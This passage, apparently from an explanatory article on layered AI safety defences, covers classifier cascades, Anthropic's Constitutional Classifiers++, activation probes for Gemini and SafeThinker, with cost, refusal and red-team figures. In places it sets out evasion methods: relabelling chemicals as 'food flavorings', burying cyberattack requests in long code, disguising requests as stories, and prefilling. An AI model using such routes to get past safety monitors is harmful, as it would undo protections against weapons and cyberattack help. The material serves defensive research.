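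Failing open looks better on those numbers, but an attacker may be able to cause the failure deliberately, as with a missing judge on a panel. Failing closed is therefore safer wherever users can influence the delay or a mistake would be hard to undo. An email assistant could fail open when summarising a newsletter and fail closed when sending a payment.

### Sending only suspicious traffic to the expensive check

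Most requests are harmless, so running every check on every request wastes computation. A cascade runs a cheap check on all traffic and sends only suspicious cases to an expensive one. If the cheap check costs c₁, the expensive check costs c₂ and a fraction f of traffic goes on to the second stage, the average cost per request is:

c₁ + f × c₂

With c₁ = 1, c₂ = 3 and f = 0.1, a tenth of users wait for the second stage and the average is 1.3, compared with 3 for running only the second-stage check on everything.

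A cascade can also reduce false refusals. In the seven-layer stack, any layer could stop a request, so each one added its own false refusals. In a simple cascade, the first stage can only refer a request to the second, and the system refuses only if the second stage also flags it. The first stage can therefore flag requests fairly readily without causing many false refusals.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

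Anthropic uses a cascade to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its Constitutional Classifiers are guard models trained on examples that another model generates from written rules about what is allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first version reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. It also increased computing costs by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

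That version checked prompts and answers separately, which left a gap. For example, attackers told Claude to call chemicals "food flavorings" so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't read the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) closed this gap with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was more robust but needed 50 percent more compute, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it.

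The proportions were close to those in the example above. The small classifier used about a third as much computation as the large one and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. Total computation fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone, but a factor of 3 came from a newer, more efficient version of the large classifier rather than from the cascade.

The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that reads the main model's activations. It works in three steps:

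1. The probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer.
2. If the score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5 percent of traffic, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange.
3. The system combines the two scores and blocks the rest of the answer if the result is too high.

The combined score is:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

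Higher scores mean that the exchange is more likely to be harmful. Suppose the system blocks exchanges that score above 0, the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3. The combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the system lets the answer continue.

The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has already calculated the activations. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

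#### Judging an unfinished answer

The probe has to judge an answer before it is complete, but the training examples carry only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful answer may start with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat those as suspicious too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's score over 16 tokens, giving z̄ₜ at position t, and weight the training loss at each position by:

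wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all positions s, and the researchers set τ to 1. If the average score is −3 in the opening and 3 at the dangerous step, a position at the dangerous step counts about 400 times as much as one in the opening. The probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. The same weighting heavily penalises any confident alarm in a harmless exchange, where one false alarm would cut off the rest of a good answer.

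#### Cost, refusals and red-team results

The table compares the four systems. Compute is relative to a version with separate prompt and answer classifiers, not to the model they protect.

| System | Relative compute | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
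| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1 percent to the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4, which is very little for a defence this strong.

The refusal rate of 0.05 percent comes from a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025. That is one request in 2,000, and some of the refused requests may have been real attacks. Anthropic describes this as an 87 percent drop from the first version's 0.38 percent. It is only about a third lower than the rate for the more recent version in the table, and both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one. The narrow subject also keeps the rate low, since few ordinary users ask anything close to weapons chemistry. These rates can't be compared with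 those in the eleven-defence benchmark, where the defences covered every kind of harm.

In the red-team test, participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight weapons-related questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if the model answered more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants found one such attack, after 30 hours, and no attack produced answers to all eight questions at that level of detail.

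This is strong evidence that the system is hard to break, but weak evidence that it is safer than earlier versions. At the rate found for the cascade with a small classifier, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. Even at the rate for the separate classifiers, they would produce one or none about 12 percent of the time. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort.

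### Attacks that the cheap stage misses

The compute-intensive second stage can't stop an attack that never reaches it. If the first stage sends 98 percent of attacks to the second, and the second blocks 95 percent of those, the cascade stops 93.1 percent. A perfect second stage would raise this only to 98 percent.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks can miss attacks hidden in long prompts. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99 percent of attacks surrounded by large amounts of code, because the harmless text diluted the signal. The probe selected for further tests, which scores a prompt by its most suspicious stretch of ten tokens, missed only 3 percent.

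Kramár and colleagues use the probe alone for clear cases in either direction and call a larger model only when the probe's score falls between two thresholds. With Gemini 2.5 Flash called on about 8 percent of requests, this cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving. The researchers also concede that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. When a model disguised harmful requests as stories, the selected probe missed 42 percent of them and Flash missed 21 percent.

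SafeThinker addresses the problem by protecting the faster route as well. Its first stage refuses clearly harmful prompts, sends uncertain ones to a slower process in which two models choose each token together, and sends apparently harmless ones to a version of the main model with extra safety training. This training matters most against prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. When the attacker wrote the first ten tokens, 3.3 percent of attacks succeeded against the full system on Llama 3. The figure rose to 38 percent when Fang and colleagues let the original model answer the apparently harmless prompts. The extra protection added little delay in their tests, but the developer has to keep a second model in memory.
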